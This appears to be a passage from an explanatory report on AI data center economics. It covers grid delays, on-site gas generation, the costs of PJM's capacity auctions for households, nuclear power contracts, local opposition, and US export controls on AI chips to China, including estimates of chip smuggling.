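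The model also assumes that a chip earns the same everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips in January 2026, prices in most countries were within 10 percent of each other, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. If a Korean site could charge that much more for twelve years, its value would rise by almost 40 percent, easily enough to rank it first of the ten, even though its 40-month time to power is the second longest. The premium applied only to inference, and new data centers could compete it away. Still, such a price difference, which nobody can forecast, would affect a site's value far more than the differences in speed.

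McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* also models a 100 MW site for AI, but attributes regional differences in cost to electricity prices and cooling. The difference arises at least partly because a colocation company rents out space and power to tenants who bring their own chips, so electricity and cooling make up much more of its total cost.

### Why the grid is slow

A grid can supply a new gigawatt only if it has enough power plants and enough wires to deliver their output, and both have become slower to add. In the United States, connecting a new power plant took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute this partly to wind and solar projects, which are smaller and more numerous than the plants the approval process was designed for. Construction of new transmission lines also fell, from 2,000 miles a year between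 2012 and 2016 to 700 miles a year between 2017 and 2021.

Equipment adds to the wait. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the average wait for one in North America has more than doubled since before the COVID-19 pandemic. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, reports that the agency puts the wait for gas turbines at five years, well above the Carnegie estimate.

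Developers often inflate the queue by applying in several places for power they need in only one. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests "vanish" when utilities ask for payment. Texas has shortened the wait to connect a power plant to two or three years, compared with five to seven in other states, by letting plants connect before all the line upgrades are finished. When the lines are full, the grid operator orders the plants to produce less.

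Data centers could make a similar bargain. Grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours and have spare capacity the rest of the time. According to IEA research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if those sites cut their demand 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. A site that shut down completely for those hours would lose about 1 percent of its revenue and 1.7 percent of its value, or $170 million. That is slightly less than a three-month delay costs, so any owner who got connected more than three months sooner would come out ahead. Using batteries or moving work to another site would reduce the loss.

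### Generating power on site

Many American developers have instead decided to generate their own power, usually with gas turbines or large gas engines. Developers expect to do so at about 30 percent of planned data centers in the United States, according to the research firm Cleanview. They can then open a data center before it is connected to the grid, and they avoid some of the argument over whether its demand raises household bills.

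In late September 2026, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, for $3.4 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports*, relays this from the Financial Times, which had it from one person who knew about the deal. Both companies declined to comment, and where the generators will go is unknown. The price includes the installation work and comes to

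$3.4 billion / 1.7 million kW = $2,000 per kilowatt

OnePWR had placed the orders about two years earlier and lacked the money to complete them, so Anthropic was also paying for a place in the queue.

At that price, 100 MW of generators would cost $200 million, about one month's revenue for the site in the model. But an owner has to buy more than 100 MW, because generators break down and need maintenance, and the load from AI servers can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the site's demand, which raises the cost to between $260 million and $340 million. Leaving aside fuel and resale value, the generators pay for themselves if they bring the opening forward by six to eight months, and in the model they bring it forward by a year.

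The Colossus data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, has roughly 460 MW of gas turbines, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The site draws about 300 MW, so if the turbines had to power it alone, they would have a margin of about 50 percent, in the middle of the IEA's range.

On-site gas can also provoke opposition, as it did at Colossus. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and xAI ran some of its turbines before it had formal air permits. The company maintained that the turbines were temporary and did not need permits at first. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over them, and Stan reports that the case was still open in November 2026. An owner has a strong incentive to start turbines before permit disputes are settled when revenue on the scale of Anthropic's contract for Colossus is at stake.

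A gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data center could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Solar panels with batteries avoid these emissions and are quick to manufacture, but they need a lot of land, and one solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the main obstacle. Google also plans a Minnesota site with 1.9 GW of wind, solar and batteries.

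Most operators treat gas generation as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid. It costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power in most markets, and few contractors have experience building it at gigawatt scale.

### Whether power is the binding limit

Developers' complete focus on getting power quickly is weak evidence for the common view that electricity now determines how much AI computing power the world can have. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites that focus and calls access to electricity "the binding constraint." But developers would pay a great deal to open a year sooner even if chips limited the industry's total, because an early opening is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each of them.

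The IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW and found that power production and distribution were barely keeping up (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Earlier in 2026, it projected that data centers of all kinds would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Investment was booming, but the agency kept its forecast close to the previous year's because it expected shortages to hold back construction. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) lists shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging as well as turbines, transformers and grid connections.

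Epoch AI has argued that American developers can get around a shortage of grid power by spending more. Electricity is such a small part of their costs that they can outbid other buyers for turbines, use less efficient engines, or build solar farms with batteries. The calculations above support this for a single developer, since Anthropic's generators cost far less than the delay they could prevent.

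The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. When Anthropic took over OnePWR's orders, it changed who gets 1.7 GW of generators but added none. High bids help the whole industry only if they lead manufacturers to expand, and *The IEA Weighs in* reports that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. It also puts on-site power proposals at 70 GW, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to serve data centers by 2030, but doubts that on-site gas will be faster than the grid for many sites, because turbines are scarce too.

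Other sources of power can grow more quickly. The highest solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Solar power stops at night, but solar, batteries and flexible demand together give developers alternatives to turbines.

Chip and memory supply limited total computing capacity in 2026 at least as much as power did, though power largely determined where and when a particular site could open. If power had been the main limit, unused chips would have piled up and manufacturers would have had spare capacity. Instead, TSMC could not meet demand even from customers whose power supply it had checked.

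That could change, and figures from the IEA and Epoch AI imply very different growth rates for electricity use. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25 percent more each year, half the 2025 growth rate of 50 percent. Epoch AI's figures imply that power use will rise by about 85 percent a year if computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and computation per watt rises 40 percent a year. Electricity figures for 2027 should show which is more accurate. Growth well below 50 percent would fit the IEA's forecast, although a shortage of chips or a fall in investment could produce the same result.

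### Multi-gigawatt sites and data centers in orbit

No data center had reached 2 GW by November 2026, but Microsoft's Fairwater site should do so in 2028. Two gigawatts is only twice the capacity Amazon has already built at New Carlisle.

OpenAI's Stargate program is a larger expansion. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* listed 0.3 GW in operation at Abilene, six more American sites under construction and a projected total of more than 9 GW by 2029. Abilene had reached 824 MW by November. If none of the other sites had opened by then, the program's capacity would have to slightly more than double every year to reach 9 GW by the end of 2029. The seven sites would average about 1.3 GW each, so OpenAI and its partners would have to build seven projects close to the size of the largest existing one, mostly in parallel. The first 147 MW at Abilene took them only 13 months, but the later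 sites have to compete with one another for turbines and transformers.

Schedules elsewhere are much longer. A 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, should begin operating in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, according to planning documents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. The hardware that had flown by then was tiny. In November 2025, for example, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. A 1 GW orbital data center would need about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels at 30 percent efficiency. It would also need more than a square kilometer of radiators, since heat can escape in a vacuum only as radiation.

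The Carnegie model can be used to estimate the value of putting the data center in orbit. Doubling the electricity price costs the 100 MW site $441 million, so free electricity would save about the same amount. Opening a year earlier would add $543 million, bringing the total to just under $1 billion. In standard racks, the site's 39,000 chips would weigh roughly 740 tonnes, at about 1.4 tonnes per 72 chips. Launching them would cost $1.1 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, about the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

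That doesn't include the panels and radiators, or the two more launches needed to replace the chips every four years. Lighter servers would help, but launch prices would probably have to fall several-fold before orbit could compete with a gas generator at $2,000 a kilowatt.

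## Who pays for data centers' electricity on the PJM grid

Data center owners can afford expensive power, but other customers on the same grid may have to pay the higher price too. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power markets for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Utility Dive reported in July 2026 that PJM's last four capacity auctions resulted in $63.6 billion in charges, of which Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion to data centers.

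### How the capacity auction works

In a capacity auction, PJM pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand peaks in a future year, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity. Customers can also take part by promising to cut their use when supplies are short. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it held the July 2026 auction only 23 months before the start of the year it covers, June 2028 to May 2029.

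PJM starts by working out how much capacity it needs. It forecasts the highest demand of the year and multiplies that by a reserve factor. According to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the peak forecast for 2028/29 was 165,954 MW, so the requirement was

165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

PJM wants total plant capacity to be 20 percent above peak demand, enough to limit shortages to one in ten years. The factor is nevertheless below 1 because PJM counts each plant only at the output it expects in the riskiest hours, which averages about 78 percent of the maximum.

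PJM then draws a demand curve, on which the price it will pay falls as the amount of capacity rises. Plant owners submit offers, and PJM accepts them from the cheapest upward until they meet the curve. It pays every seller the price at that point. *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026) explains that PJM charges the cost to utilities and other suppliers according to their customers' share of demand in the five highest summer hours.

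A new 1 GW data center adds 940 MW to PJM's capacity requirement. PJM then has to accept more expensive offers, and the higher price applies to all the capacity it buys, about 138,000 MW in July 2026. If the price rose by $10 per megawatt per day, customers would pay $505 million more a year, and the new data center would pay less than 1 percent of that increase.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results, with prices for most of the region:

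| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 6,516 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 6,831 MW |

Carrier Management (2026) counts three failed auctions in a row, but PJM's own figures put 2026/27 slightly above its target.

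The price rose ninefold between the first two auctions in the table because plant owners offered only 1,020 MW more than PJM bought for 2025/26, down from 8,530 MW more for 2024/25. Data centers were only one cause, since PJM had also started to assess plants' reliability more strictly.

### What a one-gigawatt data center pays

At the July 2026 price, a data center that draws 1 GW in the peak hours pays a yearly capacity charge of

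1,000 MW × 0.9401 × $325 × 365 = $111.5 million

PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* lists a reserve factor of 1.0894 for 2024/25, when the same site would have paid $11.5 million. Even the higher charge is less than half a percent of the roughly $24 billion a year that a new site of this size would take in under the Carnegie model's assumptions.

The charge matters much more to a household. If its supplier passed on the full cost, a household that draws 3 kilowatts in the peak hours would pay about $335 a year by the same formula, up from $35. Actual bills depend on state rules and on how much power the supplier bought in advance. PJM estimated that the 2026/27 auction alone would raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent, according to Energy Central.

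### How much data centers added

The market monitor estimates what the auction would have cost without data centers and attributes the difference to them. For 2028/29 the difference is $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of the total cost. Carrier Management reports the same estimate as an increase of more than 60 percent because it compares the $6.3 billion with the $10.1 billion the auction would have cost without them.

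About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction was for sites that developers had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If those sites never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM more than the data centers. They put the rise in residents' power bills at about 20 percent, and estimate that errors in PJM's reliability model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate is compatible with the monitor's, because when supply is almost fixed, a few gigawatts more or less of supply or demand can change the price a lot. Correcting the model and removing the data centers could therefore each save billions, though the two savings can't simply be added together.

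Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. The total wholesale cost rose from $79.57 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2025 to $116.53 in the same months of 2026, according to the monitor's figures (Utility Dive, 2026). Data centers' effect on capacity charges accounted for $10.48 of the 2026 cost, equal to 28 percent of the increase. Their actual share of the increase could be lower, because some of the $10.48 was already in the 2025 cost, or higher, because the monitor left out their effect on electricity and transmission prices.

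### Capping the price

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves PJM's rules, has allowed a price cap and floor for the four auctions from 2026/27 to 2029/30. PJM estimates that without them the July 2026 price would have been $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion, so the cap saved buyers $13.3 billion. Owners of existing power plants lost that income. The cap also benefits data centers, saving a 1 GW site about $79 million a year.

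PJM's report acknowledges the usual objection to the cap, that low prices can discourage investment in new plants. In its simulation, the extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more capacity. That figure relies on the offers owners actually made, so it is weak evidence of what they would build if they expected high prices for a decade. *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, argues that investors are also wary because data center growth is uncertain and PJM keeps changing its rules.

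Because the capacity price is already at its cap, another data center makes the shortfall larger instead of raising the price. This increases the risk of blackouts for everyone on the grid.

### Special tariffs for large users

State regulators can make data centers pay for the wires and power plants that utilities build to serve them. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff under which new data centers on AEP Ohio's network pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments for large customers of Dominion Energy, starting in 2027.

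These tariffs protect other customers if a data center opens late or not at all. Developers with firm plans lose little, while those who reserve power in several places have to pay for it or withdraw. After Ohio approved its tariff, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

But Ohio's tariff can't protect Ohio households from the capacity price, which depends on demand across the whole of PJM. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House on March 4, 2026, to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's existing rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction.

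### Making data centers bring new supply

Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation. For those that can't, he wants PJM to hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Data centers would then no longer affect the price other customers pay. They would pay more themselves but get a more reliable supply.

PJM has proposed a more limited version, a one-time purchase to fill the 2028/29 shortfall. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. PJM would divide the cost among utilities and other suppliers according to the growth of large loads in their areas. Buying the full 6,831 MW at the maximum price would cost

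6,831 MW × $555 × 365 = $1.4 billion a year

That is far less than the $13.3 billion a year it would have cost to let the main auction reach almost the same price, because only the additional suppliers would receive the higher price.

The main risk is that the contracts outlast the demand. PJM acknowledges that the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the plan's original version could expose customers to up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

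Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If they are right, the projected shortfall fell by more than 90 percent within four months of the auction. FERC accepted most of the backstop procurement plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, and PJM hopes to start buying on March 1, 2027.

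Consumer advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC on November 27 to postpone the next regular auction and exclude large data centers from its forecast. They cited the monitor's estimate that data centers would otherwise add $5 billion to $10 billion to the auction's cost. PJM replied that every forecast is uncertain and that a late change would disrupt the market. FERC had not ruled by December 4, according to Liu, and the auction was due to open on December 9 with a price cap of $337.83.

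### Cutting use at peak times

PJM bases its capacity requirement on the hours of highest demand, so a data center that reliably switches off in those hours adds almost nothing to that requirement. About 7.3 GW of such flexible demand would have closed the July 2026 shortfall without new power plants. PJM (2026) calls its plan for using such demand "Connect and Manage". Data centers would connect sooner, other customers would avoid paying for extra capacity, and plant owners would sell less capacity.

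The data center itself may gain little from shutting down to avoid its capacity charge. The $111.5 million charge equals about 41 hours of revenue for a new 1 GW site under the Carnegie assumptions. Nobody knows which five hours will determine the charge until the summer is over, so a site that shut down for four hours on each of ten hot afternoons would lose about as much as it saved. The main benefit to the owner is therefore an earlier connection.

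PJM also planned to leave new data centers out of the December auction. It dropped the plan after FERC rejected a related proposal in October, according to Liu, so the forecast still includes them.

### Federal rules on connections

States regulate electricity sales to retail customers, while FERC regulates the transmission grid and wholesale markets. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to take charge of connecting large loads to the transmission grid. Common rules would help developers by replacing procedures that differ between utilities, but would reduce the states' control.

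FERC has since ordered PJM to justify or change its rules for large loads. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order does not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). This omission is serious because transmission made up 22 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, compared with about 16 percent for capacity (Utility Dive, 2026). In July 2026, FERC also set deadlines for new reliability standards for data centers.

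A separate auction would best protect other customers from the capacity price, and tariffs would best protect them from the cost of unused wires. As of early December 2026, only the price cap and some state tariffs were in force.

### Whether nuclear contracts add power

Technology companies have also signed long contracts with nuclear plants on the PJM grid. Such a contract adds power only if the plant would otherwise have produced less.

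Microsoft's contract meets that test. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which Constellation had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. (The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2.) In 2025 Constellation was aiming to complete the restart in 2027, which would bring back about 835 MW. But Microsoft is buying the power to match the use of its own data centers, so little may be left for anyone else. The July 2026 auction did not count the reactor, since all new, expanded and reactivated plants together contributed only 525 MW.

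Amazon's contract with Talen Energy mostly reassigns existing power. In June 2025, Talen agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW through 2042 from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which has operated since the 1980s. If data centers drew the full amount, they would add about 1,800 MW to PJM's requirement, over a quarter of the July 2026 shortfall, but the plant would produce no more power than before.

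Amazon and Talen had originally planned to connect the data centers directly to the plant, but FERC rejected an expansion of that arrangement in November 2024. Under the 2025 contract the power travels over the public grid, so Amazon helps pay for the grid. The capacity shortage is about the same either way, because a direct connection removes roughly equal amounts of supply and demand from PJM's calculation.

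Plant owners argue that long contracts keep reactors open and pay for expansions. Three Mile Island did close when prices were low, but Susquehanna was very unlikely to close with capacity prices at 11 times their 2024/25 level. Talen and Amazon also agreed to explore building small reactors, which would add power if built. Nuclear capacity across PJM grew by only 125 MW, or 0.4 percent, between the last two auctions.

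### Voters and local opposition

Residents have little influence over PJM's auctions, but they can often stop a particular data center. Political Wire reported that voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

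The results match national polls listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a Pew Research Center survey that ended in August, 54 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that growing opposition could weaken the credit quality of data center projects, which would make them more expensive to finance.

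The industry answers that data centers bring jobs and taxes. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated in December 2024 that data centers supported 74,000 jobs in the state, but most of the benefit came from construction. A typical finished building employed about 50 people.

The tax argument is stronger, at least for the places that host data centers. In five Virginia localities with established data center industries, the auditor found that the industry provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. But the state gave up $928 million in fiscal year 2023 through its sales tax exemption for data centers.

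A county that rejects a data center avoids its noise and pollution but gives up the tax revenue. If the developer builds elsewhere on the PJM grid, the county's households still pay the higher capacity price.

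## US export controls on AI chips and China's response

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has few other places to get them. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, yet Chinese developers released more frontier models that year than American developers did. The controls have limited how much computing power China has, but it is much less clear how far they have limited what Chinese companies can do with it.

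### How a chokepoint gives power

Trade can benefit both sides and still give one government power over another. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace this power to the shape of economic networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

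The government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners. With its allies' agreement, the United States could monitor the system banks use to send each other payment messages and cut countries off from it. On the internet, it could collect information from the companies that run the hubs, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

The United States can refuse permission to export an AI chip, but after a sale it has no routine way to see where the chip is or who is using it. It also needs its allies' cooperation, since ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is Dutch and the chip manufacturer TSMC is Taiwanese.

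Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this kind of power into something measurable. In their model, a dominant country makes a demand and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses. A target gives in only if that costs it less than losing its supplies, so the most the dominant country can demand equals the target's loss from a cutoff:

power = log V(with access) − log V(after a cutoff)

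V is the profit the target country's firms can make. After a cutoff, they switch to the best substitutes they can find, so a country with good alternatives loses little and is hard to pressure.

The loss depends on two numbers. One is ω, the share of the target's foreign purchases that the dominant country controls. The other is σ, the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. When the controlled supplies disappear, the effective price of foreign products rises by a factor of

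(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and at 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. Their formula then gives these increases:

| Share cut off | Price multiplied by (goods) | Price multiplied by (financial services) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 75 percent | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 85 percent | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95 percent | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99 percent | 2.5 | 367 |

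For a product that is hard to replace, raising the controlled share of the market from 75 to 85 percent roughly doubles the price after a cutoff, while raising it from 85 to 95 percent quadruples it. After a cutoff, the buyer can buy only from the remaining suppliers, whose share shrinks from 25 to 15 percent in the first case and from 15 to 5 percent, a two-thirds drop, in the second.

A small rival supplier can weaken a dominant country far more than the rival's market share suggests. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, give the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it invaded Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Edward Fishman likewise argues in *Foreign Affairs* that only a near monopoly gives a country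 a chokepoint. AI chips meet that standard, since Nvidia alone has more than 85 percent of the market.

Clayton and colleagues do not estimate σ for AI chips. It is probably low at first and higher after a few years, because programmers need time to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips so that it runs well on others. Of the countries they charted, China was the least exposed to a general cutoff by the United States and its allies, because it makes so much itself. But those estimates use 2019 data for very broad sectors, which can hide dependence on a single product.

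### Which stages of the supply chain are chokepoints

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each stage of the AI supply chain with the index that American regulators apply to market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a highly concentrated market scores more than 1,800.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19 percent, top developer | 1,150 |
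| Cloud computing | 63 percent, top three companies | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74 percent, top three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57 percent, top maker | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90 percent, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100 percent, ASML | 10,000 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90 percent, China | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93 percent, China | 8,649 |
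| Gallium production | 99 percent, China | 9,804 |

Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips. Concentration is lowest in the markets closest to customers and highest near the start of the supply chain. Antitrust regulators can stop two cloud companies from merging, but they cannot create a competitor to ASML or regulate a refinery in China. Governments therefore compete for control of these early stages through export controls and subsidies.

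For most minerals, the danger is a cutoff, not a high price. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, a tenfold increase in its price adds only 0.9 percent to that cost, but a factory that cannot get the input has to stop production.

The index is only a rough guide to power because it leaves out how quickly buyers could find a substitute. Gallium scores almost as high as lithography, but it is a byproduct of refining aluminum ore, and Western refineries could recover it by adding equipment to existing plants. Buyers have no similarly quick way to replace extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

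### From the first controls to chip sales for a share of revenue

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, introduced the chip rules in October 2022. Companies needed a license to send China any chip that exceeded set limits on processing power and on the speed of its links to other chips. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), the aim was to slow China's military modernization.

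Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and BIS responded with tighter limits in 2023. It also began to require a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, but its fast memory made it useful for inference.

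In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with a rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule would have given close allies easy access to chips, denied access to adversaries, and set quotas for most other countries, including the Gulf states. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, which it considered burdensome for American companies and harmful to diplomacy.

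President Trump's policy toward China then changed direction several times. His administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it has nearly seven times the raw computing power of the H20.

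Gupta and Reddie attribute these reversals to the lack of a precise definition of the harm the controls should prevent. That let officials trade the limits for money or diplomatic gains without having to show that the danger had changed. A country that controls a chokepoint can either refuse to sell or threaten to refuse. Until 2025 the United States mostly refused, to keep China behind. It then gave up part of that advantage by allowing chip sales in return for a share of the revenue.

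BIS put the H200 policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, replacing a presumption that licenses would be denied with case-by-case review. The main conditions, listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, include tests by an independent American laboratory and proof that American customers have enough chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the rule also capped the volume going to China at half of what American customers bought. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, including anyone who used the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

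### The rules in force in December 2026

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework had left companies unsure which older rules still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sales to such subsidiaries had needed a license since 2023. Its guidance let law-abiding operators keep their existing data centers running (BIS, 2026).

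Remote access was a larger gap in the controls. A Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a foreign data center without breaking the rules, because no chip crossed China's border. The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, and BIS then issued its own rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data center now needs a license for its American AI chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also restored license requirements for dozens of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries, but the exporter has to report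 the sale.

A third part of the rule targets Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

Data centers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or end the access. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Members of both parties in Congress had accused the Commerce Department of weak enforcement.

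Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on November 18 that Nvidia no longer sold AI chips in China, even where Washington allowed it. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace."

### How many restricted chips reached China

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its latest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) presents the two statements together. The later one is strong evidence that smuggling occurs, since it went against Huang's interests, but it gives little indication of the scale.

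The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about 1 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the generation of chip. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that Chinese companies held roughly 1 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. If both estimates are about right, smuggling at least doubled China's supply. The comparison is loose because the SemiAnalysis figure runs almost a year later, so it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

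Even 1.8 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be less than 5 percent of the nearly 40 million the world was on course to have in early 2027. That many could supply a frontier developer as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, but they would not bring China close to the American total.

US export controls have worked better as a chokepoint than as a means of monitoring. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). This would give the United States some of the information that Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect describes. But the requirement depends on cooperation from companies that earn money by selling access, and it would not help locate chips that have already disappeared.

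### China's share of compute and its own chips

IAPS put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15 percent in early 2025, and the United States' share at about 75 percent. Epoch AI later put China's share at just over 5 percent, but its figure covers chips owned by Chinese companies, while the IAPS figure covers large computing clusters located in China. The difference therefore does not prove that China's share fell by two-thirds. However, the share of any country that added no chips in 2025 would have fallen that much, because the world's stock tripled.

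China has added to its supply with domestic chips, mainly from Huawei. But the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, so Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. The United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

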